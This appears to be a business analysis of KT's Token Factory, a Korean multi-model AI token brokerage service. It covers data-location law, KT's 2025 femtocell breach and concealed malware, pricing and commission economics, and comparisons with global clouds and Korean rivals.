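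Government agencies will probably have to wait for a different version of Token Factory. Lee said KT would serve the public sector from a separate cloud that follows the government's security rules, but he gave no opening date. Cloud companies need certification under the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP) to sell to the public sector, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Cloud Enters Public AI Market with CSAP-Certified AI Platform*. KT Cloud, the group's cloud company, has obtained certification for two parts of its AI Foundry platform, a document-search tool and a database. That experience should help, but the certificates don't cover Token Factory, and AI Foundry's models (among them Mi:dm 2.0 and Solar Pro 2) are older than the ones Token Factory offers.

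**A manufacturer** has the most freedom. The privacy act doesn't apply to a gearbox drawing, so the firm can send it to a brokered model if its own contracts allow it. The risk is losing a trade secret, and the firm has to rely mostly on its contract with KT for protection. A maker of chips or batteries should also check the law on exporting designated national core technologies.

Customers that can't send text outside their premises can buy KT's NPU LLM Station, a server with a Rebellions processor that runs the Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro model on site. KT aims it at organisations with network-separation rules, including public agencies, defence companies and banks, according to The Korea Times' *KT puts Korean AI chips, language model into one enterprise server*. The server can search internal documents and give the relevant passages to the model, and KT says existing AI software can connect to it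 without code changes.

The drawbacks are that the customer gets one older model instead of a catalogue, pays for the hardware even when nobody is using it, and needs its own staff to keep the server secure. For a bank that mainly wants to search its internal rules, this could still be the simplest option.

### Location, legal control and security

Foreign governments may be able to demand a customer's data even if it is stored in Korea. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Data in a US cloud company's Seoul data centre would therefore meet a requirement to stay in Korea, but American authorities could still demand it. When KT runs Google's Gemma, however, KT has the customer's text and Google does not. Korean authorities can demand that text from KT through Korean legal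 procedures.

Korea's AI Framework Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market, but the privacy act has no explicit clause of this kind, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). In practice, a Korean customer will find it much easier to pursue a claim against KT than against an overseas company whose name it doesn't know.

Neither location nor legal control keeps hackers out. For that, the customer depends on KT's security, and KT's recent record is poor.

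### KT's security record

In 2025, hackers used KT's mobile network to steal from its subscribers. They copied the authentication certificate from a lost KT femtocell, a small base station that improves weak indoor signals, into another device. Nearby phones connected to that device, which let the hackers intercept phone numbers and other identifiers. They combined these with names and birth dates from elsewhere to order mobile payments, then intercepted the confirmation codes.

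The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), Korea's privacy regulator, announced its findings in July 2026. The hackers had access for almost 11 months and exposed the data of 16,647 subscribers (PIPC, 2026). They stole about 240 million won (roughly $160,000) from 368 of them. An earlier government investigation had counted 22,227 victims, but the regulator removed companies and people with several lines (안, 2026, *개인정보위, KT에 과징금 539.8억…"불법 펨토셀로 1만6647명 정보 유출*).

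KT argued that the attack was new and hard to predict. The regulator answered that researchers had long warned about femtocells and that basic access controls would have prevented it. KT had made the certificates valid for 10 years and hadn't restricted which network addresses could connect, so devices could get in even from abroad. Token Factory now offers its customers this kind of address restriction.

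The commission fined KT 53.979 billion won (about $35 million), roughly a tenth of the group's operating profit for the third quarter of 2026. An (2026) reports in *'Personal Data Breach' at KTCorporation* that the commission rated the breach "serious" rather than "extremely serious" after considering its scale, the type of data and KT's compensation of victims. The commission also ordered KT to tighten access controls and clarify the duties of its chief privacy officer.

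A separate case is more worrying for Token Factory's customers. KT learned in March 2024 that malware had infected servers in its IT network, but didn't report the infection. The regulator later counted 38 infected servers. In 2025, KT deleted logs from 10 servers, then told investigators it had no data about the infected machines. After forensic work exposed the deletion, KT handed over logs it had stored elsewhere, but the deadline had passed. The regulator still couldn't establish what had happened to the personal data on the 38 servers, because the network logs it needed were missing.

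The regulator decided to file a criminal complaint against KT for obstructing the investigation. Penalties for concealing the infection will follow separately, according to 김 (2026), in *과징금 540억원 맞은 KT···"악성코드 감염 은폐 처벌은 별도"(종합)*. The science ministry had already fined KT 26.25 million won (about $17,000) for two late reports on the 2025 hack and for not reporting the 2024 malware, according to The Korea Times (2026). Such a small fine gives a large company little reason to report promptly.

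KT apologised in July and promised to rebuild its privacy protection from the ground up and spend more on security, according to 안 (2026), in *KT, 539.8억 과징금에 "무겁게 받아들여…의결서 검토 후 입장 결정*. Park Yoon-young's July investment plan had already set aside money for security. KT received the written decision on the fine in September and has until December to challenge it in court, reports 박 (2026), in *KT, 펨토셀 과징금 행정소송 본격 검토...개인정보위 의결서 수령*. Searches in early December found no report of a lawsuit.

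Both incidents began before Token Factory existed, and neither shows a flaw in it. But they do give customers a reason to care about the 30-day copies, since hackers could steal text that KT keeps. They also show why customers shouldn't rely on KT to disclose security problems voluntarily. Under amendments passed in February 2026, a company that handles personal data must notify people even when a breach is only possible, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). It must also report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours if hackers gained access or the data concerns at least 1,000 people.

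A Token Factory customer might have to send such notices to its own clients, so it needs to hear from KT quickly. Its contract could require KT to report any suspected intrusion within 24 hours and preserve the access logs. The customer could also ask whether KT's security and privacy certification covers Token Factory, since the regulator says the certification covers only some of KT's IT services.

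## What does it cost, and how does KT expect to make money?

Companies on Token Factory's Standard plan pay for the tokens they use, while those on the Enterprise plan negotiate a discount. KT expects to earn most of its money by running models itself and by selling network lines, cloud services and AX projects to the same customers. It doesn't want to depend on commission from brokering other companies' models, which would bring in very little.

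### The two plans

Lee Jin-hyung told reporters in October that Standard customers could pay a bill afterwards or buy credit in advance, according to 안. 전 reports that KT's service notice of 29 October gives December as the release date for the prepaid product, so only billing afterwards seems to have been ready at launch. Most companies prefer a monthly bill, and 박 and 홍 write that KT designed its plans with this in mind. Prepaid credit would suit a small team that wants a firm spending limit, provided KT stops answering requests when the credit runs out.

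On the Enterprise plan, the discount depends on how much the customer uses and how long it commits. KT can add a private line, which keeps the traffic off the public internet, and a service-level agreement. KT's terms also provide for an installed version, in which KT supplies the system as well as the platform.

A long commitment is risky while token prices are falling. Suppose a company commits for a year at 20% below today's prices, and KT's pay-as-you-go prices then fall steadily to half of today's level by the end of the year. The average pay-as-you-go price over the year would be 75% of today's, so the company would have paid less without the commitment. Negotiating a percentage off each month's Standard price would be safer.

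### Are KT's own models cheaper there?

Lee said KT planned to charge less for the seven models it runs itself than customers would pay to use them individually. Customers can see the prices in the catalogue, but searches found no published copy, so this is hard to check.

The best guide to what KT can charge for Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro on Token Factory is KT's price on OpenRouter, 20 cents per million input tokens and 80 cents per million output tokens. Korean companies can buy the model there too. If OpenRouter added a fee of about 5%, they would pay 21 and 84 cents, and KT would struggle to charge much more on Token Factory. It might be able to charge a little more to customers who don't want their text to pass through OpenRouter.

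The saving KT promises depends on which provider's price it is compared with. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Other companies also host the model, and OpenRouter listed output prices from $9.60 to $18 before KT's launch. If KT charged $12 per million output tokens, it would be 20% cheaper than Moonshot but 25% more expensive than the cheapest host listed.

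KT may not have much room to undercut other hosts. SemiAnalysis notes that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit parameters, so Moonshot has probably already reduced the model's size from 5.6 terabytes to 1.4. Every other host would benefit from that reduction too.

Customers who tried the self-run models in November can also expect higher prices, because KT's 30% launch discount was due to end on 30 November. A company that paid $700 in November would pay $1,000 for the same use in December, an increase of 43%.

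### From a token record to an invoice

A phone company logs each call in a call detail record, which includes the numbers involved, the time and the duration. Its billing software looks up the customer's rate and adds the charge to the monthly bill. Lee said KT bills for tokens in the same way, by creating a token detail record (TDR), applying a tariff to it and combining the charges in a single invoice.

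The record of each request must identify the customer, presumably through the API key, as well as the time, model and token count. KT hasn't published the full format, but the record needs separate counts of input, cached input and output tokens because each can have a different price.

Here is how a month's records might turn into a bill. The amounts of use are invented, and the prices are KT's on OpenRouter for Mi:dm and Moonshot's own for Kimi K3:

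| Team | Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro | 200 million | 20 million | $56 |
| Engineering | Kimi K3 | 20 million | 2 million | $90 |
| Total | | 220 million | 22 million | $146 |

The engineers used a tenth as many tokens as the lawyers but had a larger bill. If half of their input had been cached, at Moonshot's cached price of 30 cents per million tokens, they would have paid $63 instead of $90. A 10% Enterprise discount would reduce the original total to $131.40.

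A token bill is harder to check than a phone bill because customers can time their calls but can't count the hidden reasoning tokens a model produces before it answers. For models that KT brokers, KT may itself rely on a count from the company that runs the model. Most APIs return token counts with each answer, so customers can at least save these and compare the total with the invoice.

The 30-day copies of questions and answers described earlier are separate from the billing details, so KT could stop making them without affecting the bill.

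Exchange rates can also change what a Korean customer pays. The dollar figures reported for Park Yoon-young's July investment plan imply a rate of about 1,525 won to the dollar. By November, IANS's *KT Corp's Q3 operating profit down amid data breach fallout, AI expenditures* (2026) used a rate of about 1,344. A model with a fixed dollar price therefore became about 12% cheaper in won, though the won could weaken again. A company on a long contract has reason to ask which rate KT uses for models priced in dollars.

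### Commission on brokered models

According to 박 and 홍, Lee said that global brokers charge a commission of about 5% and that KT would not make commissions its main source of income. At that rate, KT would receive $500 from a customer who spends $10,000 a month on brokered models, and would have to pay for customer support, billing and the platform out of that. KT hasn't said what it charges.

KT would need many such customers for the commission to add much to its revenue. One percent of its third-quarter revenue was about 70 billion won, or $52 million at IANS's rate. At $1,500 in commission per customer each quarter, KT would need almost 35,000 customers to earn that much.

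When KT gets a model through OpenRouter, OpenRouter also takes a cut. If each company added 5%, $10,000 worth of tokens would cost the customer $11,025. Prompt compression could offset these fees, but it would also reduce KT's commission. If it cut a $10,000 bill by 19%, a 5% commission would fall from $500 to $405.

A percentage fee also gives the biggest customers the most reason to leave. A company that spends $10,000 across eight models may be willing to pay $500 to avoid eight contracts and invoices. One that spends $1 million a month on a single model would pay $50,000 for much the same convenience, and it could sign directly with the developer. KT can offer a discount to keep that customer, but it has little room to cut a 5% fee.

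### Selling tokens from KT's own processors

When KT runs a model itself, it keeps what customers pay, minus any share for the model's developer, but it has to pay for the processors whether or not anyone uses them.

Suppose a server can process 10,000 tokens a second, counting input and output together. (This speed is invented, and real speeds vary enormously with the model and the hardware.) At full capacity, it could process 864 million tokens a day. If customers sent four input tokens for every output token, and KT charged Mi:dm's OpenRouter prices, input and output would each bring in about $138 a day, or $276 in total. At 30% of capacity, daily revenue would be about $83.

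| Share of capacity sold | Daily income at Mi:dm's price | If the price fell by 30% | If the price fell by 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $276 | $194 | $47 |
| 60% | $166 | $116 | $28 |
| 30% | $83 | $58 | $14 |

The last column uses this year's fall in OpenRouter's average price. This is a harsh test because part of the fall came from customers switching to cheaper models.

If the server cost $150 a day to own and run (also an invented figure), KT would break even at 54% use. A 30% price cut would raise the break-even point to 78%, and after an 83% cut KT would lose money even on a full server. Better software can offset falling prices by getting more tokens out of the same machine, but KT then has to find buyers for the extra tokens.

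Keeping servers busy is difficult when most customers are Korean offices. A server that ran at 90% of capacity for nine hours every weekday and sat idle the rest of the time would average only 24% over the week. Selling through OpenRouter could help, because much of the American working day falls during the Korean night. KT could also offer a discount for jobs that can wait until night, such as summarising a large archive.

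Offering more models can make the problem worse. KT plans to run a few more itself in 2027, and each one needs memory on some processors even when few people are using it. If customers mainly switch to the new models from the existing seven, KT will earn the same income from more machines.

### Lines, cloud services and AX projects

KT could earn more from selling other services to its existing business customers than from selling tokens. 박 and 홍 report that KT plans to sell Token Factory together with private lines, private cloud (computing reserved for one customer) and the building of AI agents. If KT won a $200,000 contract to build an agent and kept 10% as profit, it would make $20,000, as much as 40 months of commission on the $10,000 customer's bill.

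The agent would then use tokens every time it ran. Park Sang-won told investors in November that KT also wants to run and improve customers' AI systems after building them, to bring in recurring income, according to 안. KT calls this service "managed AX". Token Factory fits this plan because a company that has hired KT to run its agent has little reason to look for another token supplier.

This arrangement gives KT a conflict of interest, though. KT would design the agent and also profit from every token the agent uses, so it would have less reason to make the agent economical. A customer could deal with this by agreeing with KT on a maximum cost per completed job.

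Bundling also makes it harder to judge Token Factory's success. KT could give away tokens to win a contract for private lines, or discount the lines to win a token customer, and in either case the revenue split between the two would mean little. According to 홍 (2026), in *KT, 3분기 통신 본업 회복..."내년부터 B2B AX 매출 본격화*, KT aims to at least double its 2025 AX revenue by 2028, which requires growth of about 26% a year. But KT has no public target for Token Factory, and it could reach the AX target with almost no revenue from it.

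### Is the business case convincing?

Consultants are fairly optimistic about telecom companies selling AI. 심 (2026), in *'재주 부리는 곰' 이제 그만…AI 시대엔 달라질까[AI 간판 단 통신사③]*, reports that McKinsey sees opportunities in AI services and security for businesses. Deloitte's Korean firm recommends that carriers use their customer base and billing systems to sell plans based on models and token use. Both firms have a reason to be optimistic, since they sell advice to companies considering such changes.

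심's headline refers to a Korean proverb about a bear that performs tricks while its owner takes the money. Telecom companies feel they were the bear in the internet age, because they built the networks while platform companies made much of the profit. This could easily happen again if KT brokers access to other companies' models, since KT would look after the customer while OpenAI or another developer took most of the payment. KT has a better chance of avoiding this with models it runs itself, particularly open-weight ones that it can run without paying the developer.

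Other carriers are trying similar products. Singtel of Singapore launched a token service for businesses on 1 November 2026. According to 심, China Telecom has sold individuals 10 million tokens a month for 9.9 yuan since May, or about 14 cents per million tokens. Mi:dm's average price in the server example is 32 cents per million. If Korean customers came to expect Chinese prices, KT would have to run its servers very cheaply.

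KT's most likely customers are probably medium-sized Korean companies that already buy its telecom lines or cloud services and use several AI models. They would value having a single Korean contract and invoice, and they spend too little for a model developer to offer them special terms. Large technology companies can negotiate directly with model developers, and small software firms can sign up with OpenRouter in minutes.

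Banks would be attractive customers too, because they have reasons to choose models that run in Korea and may pay for private lines. But in early November, even Enterprise customers couldn't yet stop KT from storing their questions and answers. A bank that needs that option may wait, and KT would then earn less from the servers meant for that bank.

### What the third-quarter results show

KT's operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 fell 6.1% to 505.3 billion won, and its net profit fell 17.5% to 367.3 billion won. 안 attributes the fall in operating profit to the comparison with a year earlier, when KT had a one-off gain from property sales. Without its subsidiaries, KT made 299.3 billion won. This was less than it made a year earlier, partly because it compensated customers after the 2025 hack and spent money expanding its AX business.

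These results don't show how well Token Factory is selling, because the quarter ended a month before the launch. They could include the cost of preparing the service but no income from its customers.

KT was the only one of the three big carriers whose operating profit fell, according to 서 (2026), in *이통 3사 3분기 실적 '희비'…SKT·LGU+ 영업익 증가, KT 나홀로 감소[종합]*. SK Telecom's rose more than tenfold and LG U+'s rose 84%. The contrast exaggerates how poorly KT did, because both rivals had large one-off costs in the quarter used for comparison.

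The outlook for KT's older businesses explains its interest in new ones better than the profit figure does. The head of its consumer division told investors that combined revenue from mobile, internet and television would probably not exceed last year's. Revenue from business services fell 0.7% because a large project had ended, although AX revenue grew. *KT, 통신 회복세에 AX 성장…누적 AX 매출 1조 돌파* (박, 2026) reports that cumulative AX revenue passed 1 trillion won, probably counting from the start of the year.

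New orders from businesses rose more than 20% over the first nine months, and KT expects them to start producing substantial revenue in 2027. But much of the increase came from data centres, where tenants that bring their own processors pay KT for space and electricity. These orders are therefore better evidence of demand for data-centre space than for tokens.

According to 홍, Park Sang-won said on the earnings call that KT would expand brokerage and its own inference in a balanced way. That gives brokerage a larger role than Lee suggested in October, although Park still aims in the long term to add GPUs and produce more tokens in Korea. Because KT's own inference is profitable only when its servers are busy, it would make sense for KT to start with brokerage, see which open-weight models customers use most, and then buy processors to run those.

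### Who has signed up?

Lee said in October that some companies were preparing to use Token Factory before its launch, and that KT could probably name customers with contracts by December. On the November earnings call, KT named Woori Bank as a customer for an AI contact centre and said it was working with three large hospitals. These are AX projects. No Token Factory customer appears in 홍's or 안's account of the call, though in early December Lee's timetable still had a few weeks to run.

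KT's business would be easier to judge from the number of customers paying full price after the November discount, the share of their spending that goes to models KT runs itself, and how busy KT's servers are. A list of well-known customers would help a little, but a company can sign a contract and send only a few test requests.

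## How does it compare with global cloud providers and Korean rivals?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell broader services than KT does, and many large companies already keep their data on those clouds. KT's main advantage is that it runs seven models in Korea and can sell them with a private line. Reports that Token Factory is the first service of its kind in Korea are mostly wrong. Cafe24, a Korean e-commerce company, was already offering more than 120 models through one API four months earlier.

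### The three global clouds

Amazon's service, Bedrock, has been generally available since September 2023. Microsoft's has been called Microsoft Foundry since November 2025, and Google's is best known as Vertex AI. The KT column below describes the October 2026 launch. The other three cover what each company had announced by the end of 2025, so buyers may want to check the live catalogues, especially for models missing from the table.

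| | KT Token Factory | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 73, with more than 500 planned | Nearly 100, from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and others | More than 11,000, mostly open-weight, plus GPT and Claude | More than 200, including Gemini, Claude and open-weight models |
| Leading models missing | Claude and Gemini not confirmed | Gemini and OpenAI's closed GPT models | Gemini | OpenAI's closed GPT models |
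| Automatic routing | Among the models the customer allows | Between two models of one family | Among models from several developers | Trial tool for Gemini models only |
| Processing in Korea | The seven self-run models | Some models | Some models | Some models |
| Certification for Korean public bodies | None found; separate cloud planned | Lowest tier, 2025 | Lowest tier, 2024 | Lowest tier, 2025 |
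| Billing | One KT invoice | Part of the Amazon cloud bill | Part of the Azure bill | Part of the Google Cloud bill |
| Links to other systems | KT's private lines, private cloud and agent projects | Amazon's storage, databases and access rules | Azure and Microsoft's office software | Google's databases and office software |

The model counts aren't really comparable. Most of Foundry's 11,000 are open-weight models that a customer has to load onto a rented machine, which costs money by the hour even when idle. KT's 73 and Bedrock's 100 or so are ready to call, and customers normally pay by the token.

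None of the three clouds had every leading model. Only Google offered Gemini, and only Microsoft offered both Claude and OpenAI's closed models. Amazon may have added OpenAI's closed models since then, because OpenAI signed a $38 billion computing deal with it in November 2025. OpenRouter carries all three model families, so KT could offer a better selection than any single cloud if it connects the whole OpenRouter catalogue.

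KT's router can choose from a wider range of models than Amazon's, which chooses within one model family, such as between a large and a small Claude model. Amazon advertised savings of up to 30% when it released the feature in 2025, but warned in its documentation that the router was optimised only for English. That gives KT an opportunity with Korean customers, though KT still has to show that its router handles Korean well. Microsoft's router is closer to KT's, since it can pick among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others.

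### A Seoul region doesn't always mean processing in Seoul

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have data centres in the Seoul area, but a customer can choose Seoul and still have its text processed abroad. For some models on Bedrock, Amazon may forward a request from Seoul to Tokyo, Sydney or another city with spare processors, then return the answer through Seoul. Microsoft and Google have similar "global" options, which often get new models first.

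A customer can avoid this by choosing a model that the cloud company runs entirely within the Seoul region, but fewer models are available this way. KT's Korea-only setting does much the same thing and leaves seven models to choose from. But KT is a Korean company, while the three cloud companies remain subject to American demands for data wherever they store it.

On paper, the global cloud providers are ahead of Token Factory on public-sector certification. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all obtained the lowest tier of Korea's cloud security certificate between December 2024 and spring 2025. That tier is for systems that handle no personal data, so an agency could use these clouds for a public website but not for citizens' tax records. The certificates were for cloud infrastructure, and an agency would have to check whether they also cover the AI models.

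For large companies, the last row of the table may matter most. If a firm's documents are already in Amazon's storage, Bedrock can read them under the firm's existing access rules. To use Token Factory for the same job, the firm would have to connect it to Amazon's storage, decide who may send what to KT, and keep a second set of logs. KT can do that work as a paid project, but the firm already has such a connection with Amazon.

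### What KT owes Microsoft

KT's previous chief executive, Kim Young-seop, signed a five-year partnership with Microsoft in 2024. Asia Business Daily reports that the companies planned to jointly invest 2.4 trillion won, half of it in research and development. They agreed to build Korean AI models and a cloud for public bodies and banks, and set up a company to advise businesses on AX. KT forecast up to 4.6 trillion won in AX revenue over the five years from 2025.

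The main model was due by mid-2025. KT unveiled it that October as SOTA K, which it developed with Microsoft from OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *KT sharpens AI-change strategy across telecom and enterprise* (Tomás, 2026). SOTA K isn't among the seven models that KT runs itself on Token Factory, which is unsurprising because OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's parameters. Still, its absence shows how far KT has moved from its 2024 plan to make a version of GPT its flagship Korean model, now that it promotes Mi:dm.

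The move began before the current management arrived. Asia Business Daily's *KT Shifts Focus from Big Tech Collaboration to In-House AI Development* reports that KT released Mi:dm 2.0 for anyone to use in July 2025, as the government was pressing for AI that didn't depend on foreign companies. Many people at KT had thought it more realistic to build on big tech's models than to develop their own.

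Park Yoon-young's management said in July 2026 that it would keep working with Microsoft while adding other partners, as 안 reports. In August KT signed an agreement with Microsoft Korea and the retail arm of the agricultural co-operative Nonghyup, after moving Nonghyup's online food shop to a public cloud (박 (2026), in *KT·농협경제지주·한국MS, 유통 AX 혁신 맞손*). In September KT widened its work with a Korean cloud company, Okestro Cloud, to cover AX services, data centres and GPUs (한 (2026), in *오케스트로 클라우드, KT와 AI 사업 키운다…AIDC·GPU 전방위 협력*).

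KT may not have much choice about keeping Microsoft. Lee Hoon-ki, a Democratic Party lawmaker, told a parliamentary audit on 23 October that KT's total Microsoft-related commitment was about 1.365 trillion won, or roughly a billion dollars. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] KT-MS 클라우드 전환 사업 우려…"데이터 주권 차원에서 접근해야* reports that KT wouldn't give Lee the yearly amounts, its actual spending or the unused balance. KT also withheld information on Microsoft's investment, calling it a trade secret.

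Spread evenly over five years, 1.365 trillion won would be 273 billion won a year, more than half of the KT group's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. Under contracts like this, the customer often has to pay for the committed amount even if it uses less. It isn't public whether KT's contract works this way or whether the models on Azure count toward the total, but if both are true, KT has a reason to send Token Factory's GPT requests to Microsoft.

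Lee also worried about whether KT could get its data back or move it to another cloud when the contract ends. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that the government should look into the risks to personal data and data sovereignty, but needed to consider how to approach a private company's business. Four days later, KT presented Token Factory partly as a way to keep data in Korea.

### When KT's rivals are also its suppliers

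A brokered request may well run on one of the three clouds. If KT brokers Claude through OpenRouter, for example, a Korean customer's request could pass through KT and OpenRouter and then run on Amazon's machines. The customer could have bought access to the same model directly from Amazon. KT adds its own invoice, controls and support, which are worth more to a firm without an Amazon account.

Some requests nominally sent abroad might be processed in a KT data centre. The head of KT Cloud said in 2024 that the Microsoft partnership would expand Azure in its data centres, but KT hasn't said whether any of Token Factory's brokered models run there. If they did, KT could offer GPT with processing in Korea, which would be a much stronger selling point than another open-weight model.

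KT competes with the global cloud providers for customers' AI contracts, but it depends on them for some of its models and probably some of its machines. It also helps them find customers. *KT, 충청 제조·방산 AX 공개...MS·AWS와 현장 해법 제시* (박, 2026) reports that KT held an event with Microsoft and Amazon in Daejeon on 30 September to show manufacturers and defence companies how to adopt AI. A manufacturer there might have chosen Token Factory, Microsoft's Foundry or Amazon's Bedrock, and KT could have earned money by integrating any of them.

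### SK Telecom and LG U+

SK Telecom's chief executive, Jung Jai-hun, announced a "token gateway" to employees on 8 October, 19 days before KT presented Token Factory. The plan sounds very similar to KT's. The gateway would send simple summaries and translations to light, fast models and hard reasoning to stronger ones, and it would show companies how many tokens each department used. *SKT는 왜 토큰 게이트웨이로 눈길 돌렸나* (홍, 2026) quotes an SK Telecom official as saying that the gateway would also manage how much of a job a company lets AI do.

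SK Telecom has no gateway on the market yet, has announced no launch date or prices, and is still working out what the service will be. It already has what it needs to build one: 23 million subscribers, its own AX K2 model, and the same billing experience that KT advertises. A business that needs a gateway this winter can't buy one from SK Telecom, but one negotiating a three-year contract with KT might want the right to leave early in case a competing service launches.

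SK Telecom is planning far more data centre capacity than KT, which plans to add 1 gigawatt. *SK텔레콤, 해외 5GW AIDC 추가 확보 나선다…아시아 AI 인프라 허브로* (박, 2026) reports an internal plan for 20 gigawatts by 2035, with 15 in Korea and 5 abroad, probably starting in Japan. That ambition would need enormous outside investment, and SK Telecom hopes to fill much of the space with American technology companies. The plan gives little indication of whether SK Telecom will sell tokens to a Korean insurer more cheaply than KT.

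LG U+ has concentrated on getting more out of its machines. ZDNet Korea reported on 2 October that LG U+ had raised its token throughput fourfold by using GPUs and electricity more efficiently. If LG U+ could sell all the extra tokens, its hardware cost per token would fall by 75%. In the invented server example from the previous section, a fourfold increase would lower KT's break-even point from 54% of capacity to about 14%. But the size of the gain depends on how efficient LG U+'s system was before, and a company that starts from a poor setup can easily quadruple its output.

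LG U+ plans to turn its token-saving technology into a business in 2027. For now, its AI efforts are mainly in call centres and in taking its AI phone assistant, ixi-O, abroad, according to 정 (2026), *AI 토큰부터 상담봇까지"···이통3사, 탈통신 수익원 확보 속도*. Of the three Korean carriers, only KT sells a multi-model service.

### Naver, Samsung SDS and LG CNS

Korea's internet and IT-services companies probably compete more directly with KT for business customers than the other carriers do. Each approaches the market differently.

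Naver develops its own family of models, HyperCLOVA X, and rents them out through its CLOVA Studio service. It can also install them in a customer's own data centre. This makes Naver a strong candidate for organisations that want a Korean model from a Korean supplier, but a weaker one for those that want to switch between models from many developers.

Samsung SDS and LG CNS build and run computer systems for large companies, including their own affiliates. Since 2024, Samsung SDS has sold FabriX, which connects a company's data to models from several developers. In December 2025 it agreed to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in Korea. LG CNS launched AgenticWorks, a platform for building agents, in August 2025 and works closely with the Canadian model developer Cohere. Both companies know their customers' accounting and factory systems in detail, which is more useful than KT's knowledge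 of their phone lines when an agent has to find out why a shipment is late.

### Smaller Korean services

Several smaller companies overlap with Token Factory more directly.

BizRouter was advertising a service for Korean companies in May 2026. Its website lists automatic routing, an option to keep data in Korea, checks for personal data, and billing in won with a Korean tax invoice. These functions are very similar to Token Factory's, though BizRouter's site names far fewer models than KT's. BizRouter claims that it sends 80% of everyday questions to Korean models and cuts the average bill by 42%.

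Cafe24 followed on 23 June with its LLM Router, which includes GPT, Claude and Gemini, according to 이데일리's *카페24, GPT·클로드·제미나이 한데 묶는 ‘LLM 라우터’ 출시* (2026). It offered more than 120 models, over 60% more than KT did at launch.

Liner, an AI search company, released an API in September that chooses a model by the difficulty of the question. *질문 난이도 따라 LLM 골라 쓴다…라이너, 모델 API 출시* (이, 2026) reports a saving of more than 50%, with apparently only 43% of questions going to a top model. Assuming every question uses the same number of tokens, that is plausible if the other 57% cost no more than about 12% of the top model's price.

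KT attributes only 5% to routing, but the two companies may have started from very different models. A customer should ask each company what it compared its router with.

Two November releases address narrower needs. Uracle's Orda API Gateway gives a company one access point for the AI services it uses and controls permissions, costs and approvals, according to *유라클, 기업 AI 사용·비용 통합 관리…'오르다 API 게이트웨이' 출시* (남, 2026). Sionic AI's OpenGateway focuses on speed, and *사이오닉에이아이, AI 답변 기다리는 시간 줄인다…생성 속도 5배* (이, 2026) reports that it generates text from open-weight models up to five times as fast, which would help with coding agents and customer service.

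### Was KT first in Korea?

KT was not the first to offer Korean companies pay-as-you-go access to many models on one platform. Cafe24's service was already doing the same basic job in June, and Bedrock and OpenRouter were also available. 정 reports that KT is the first in Korea to launch such a service with more than 500 models, but it had 73 on launch day. If KT did reach 500 in November, it may now have the largest catalogue of any Korean supplier.

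안 also writes that KT signed Korea's first official partnership with OpenRouter. But 서 notes that Upstage had already joined OpenRouter as a model supplier in August, so KT wasn't the first Korean company to have a formal relationship with it. KT could still be the first to both supply models to OpenRouter and buy models from it for resale.

The best-supported claim is that KT was the first of Korea's three big carriers to sell such a service. It was also early in announcing the idea. At Park's July press conference, a reporter said this seemed to be the first time a telecom company had officially talked about a token business. That was true only within Korea, since Chinese carriers were already selling tokens.

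KT is first among carriers, with a few months' lead over SK Telecom. That lead matters much less to buyers, who can already choose from half a dozen Korean services and three global ones.

### A start-up that wants the newest models

A five-person software company that wants to try each new model on the day it comes out would be better off using OpenRouter or going directly to the model developers. KT would have to add the model to its catalogue first, and its router can't make good use of a model until KT has tested it. A company that small also has little need for KT's private lines or service guarantees.

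At a 5% commission, a start-up that spends $2,000 a month would pay $100 a month to be able to switch between models. It might also ask the global cloud providers about free start-up credits, which could be worth far more than any savings from routing.

If the founders want a Korean supplier, Cafe24 looks like a better fit than KT for now, because it named Claude and Gemini at launch and KT didn't. Token Factory would become more attractive if the start-up began selling to Korean banks or hospitals and had to promise to keep their data in the country.

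### A bank that needs processing in Korea

KT has the most to offer in this case. A bank could limit its staff to the self-run models, reach them over a private line, and deal with a Korean company if something went wrong. When reporters asked in July where KT would focus its AX business, Park named finance first.

But a careful bank probably wouldn't sign yet, because it's unclear what KT stores and because of KT's security record. According to 홍 and 박, KT told reporters that it keeps no prompts unless a customer asks it to, but 전 found in early November that KT's own documents described storage by default. In October the head of the broadcasting and communications regulator said that an investigation into whether KT had misled customers about hacking was complete, and that the regulator had sent KT a draft corrective order in September. He said the regulator could ban KT from signing up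 new subscribers for up to three months if it confirmed the violations (안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] KT 해킹 숨기고 '안전 홍보' 의혹⋯김종철 "신규 가입 제한도 검토*). Such a ban would presumably apply to phone customers rather than Token Factory, but a bank's risk committee would still want to know the outcome.

For the most sensitive work, a model installed inside the bank is safer, whether it comes from KT, Naver or another supplier. For less sensitive work, a global cloud is also realistic. Megazone Cloud, a Korean company that helps businesses use global clouds, won a Microsoft award in November partly for spreading AI in finance while meeting security rules, according to *메가존클라우드, MS '올해의 파트너상' 한국 부문 수상* (한, 2026). The bank would need written confirmation that each model it uses runs entirely in Korea.

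KT would have the best offer of the three if its contract guaranteed that it stored none of the bank's text and KT could prove it. Until then, the bank could test whether the seven models are good enough in a small trial with invented customer records, which would put no one's data at risk.

### A manufacturer already on one global cloud

A car-parts maker with its drawings, maintenance records and staff accounts on Azure should normally start with Foundry, unless it has a strong reason to send those documents to KT. The company's engineers can use Foundry's models under their existing access rules, and the spending may count toward a discount negotiated with Microsoft.

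One possible reason is an outage. Microsoft had a 36-hour global failure in November 2026, according to *MS는 36시간 먹통, 美 하늘은 마비…글로벌 IT 대란이 남긴 의미는* (장 and 김, 2026). A service that is available 99.9% of the time can be down for just under nine hours a year, so a 36-hour failure would use up about four years' worth of downtime. If the factory's inspection system relied on AI, losing it for that long could cost more than a year of tokens.

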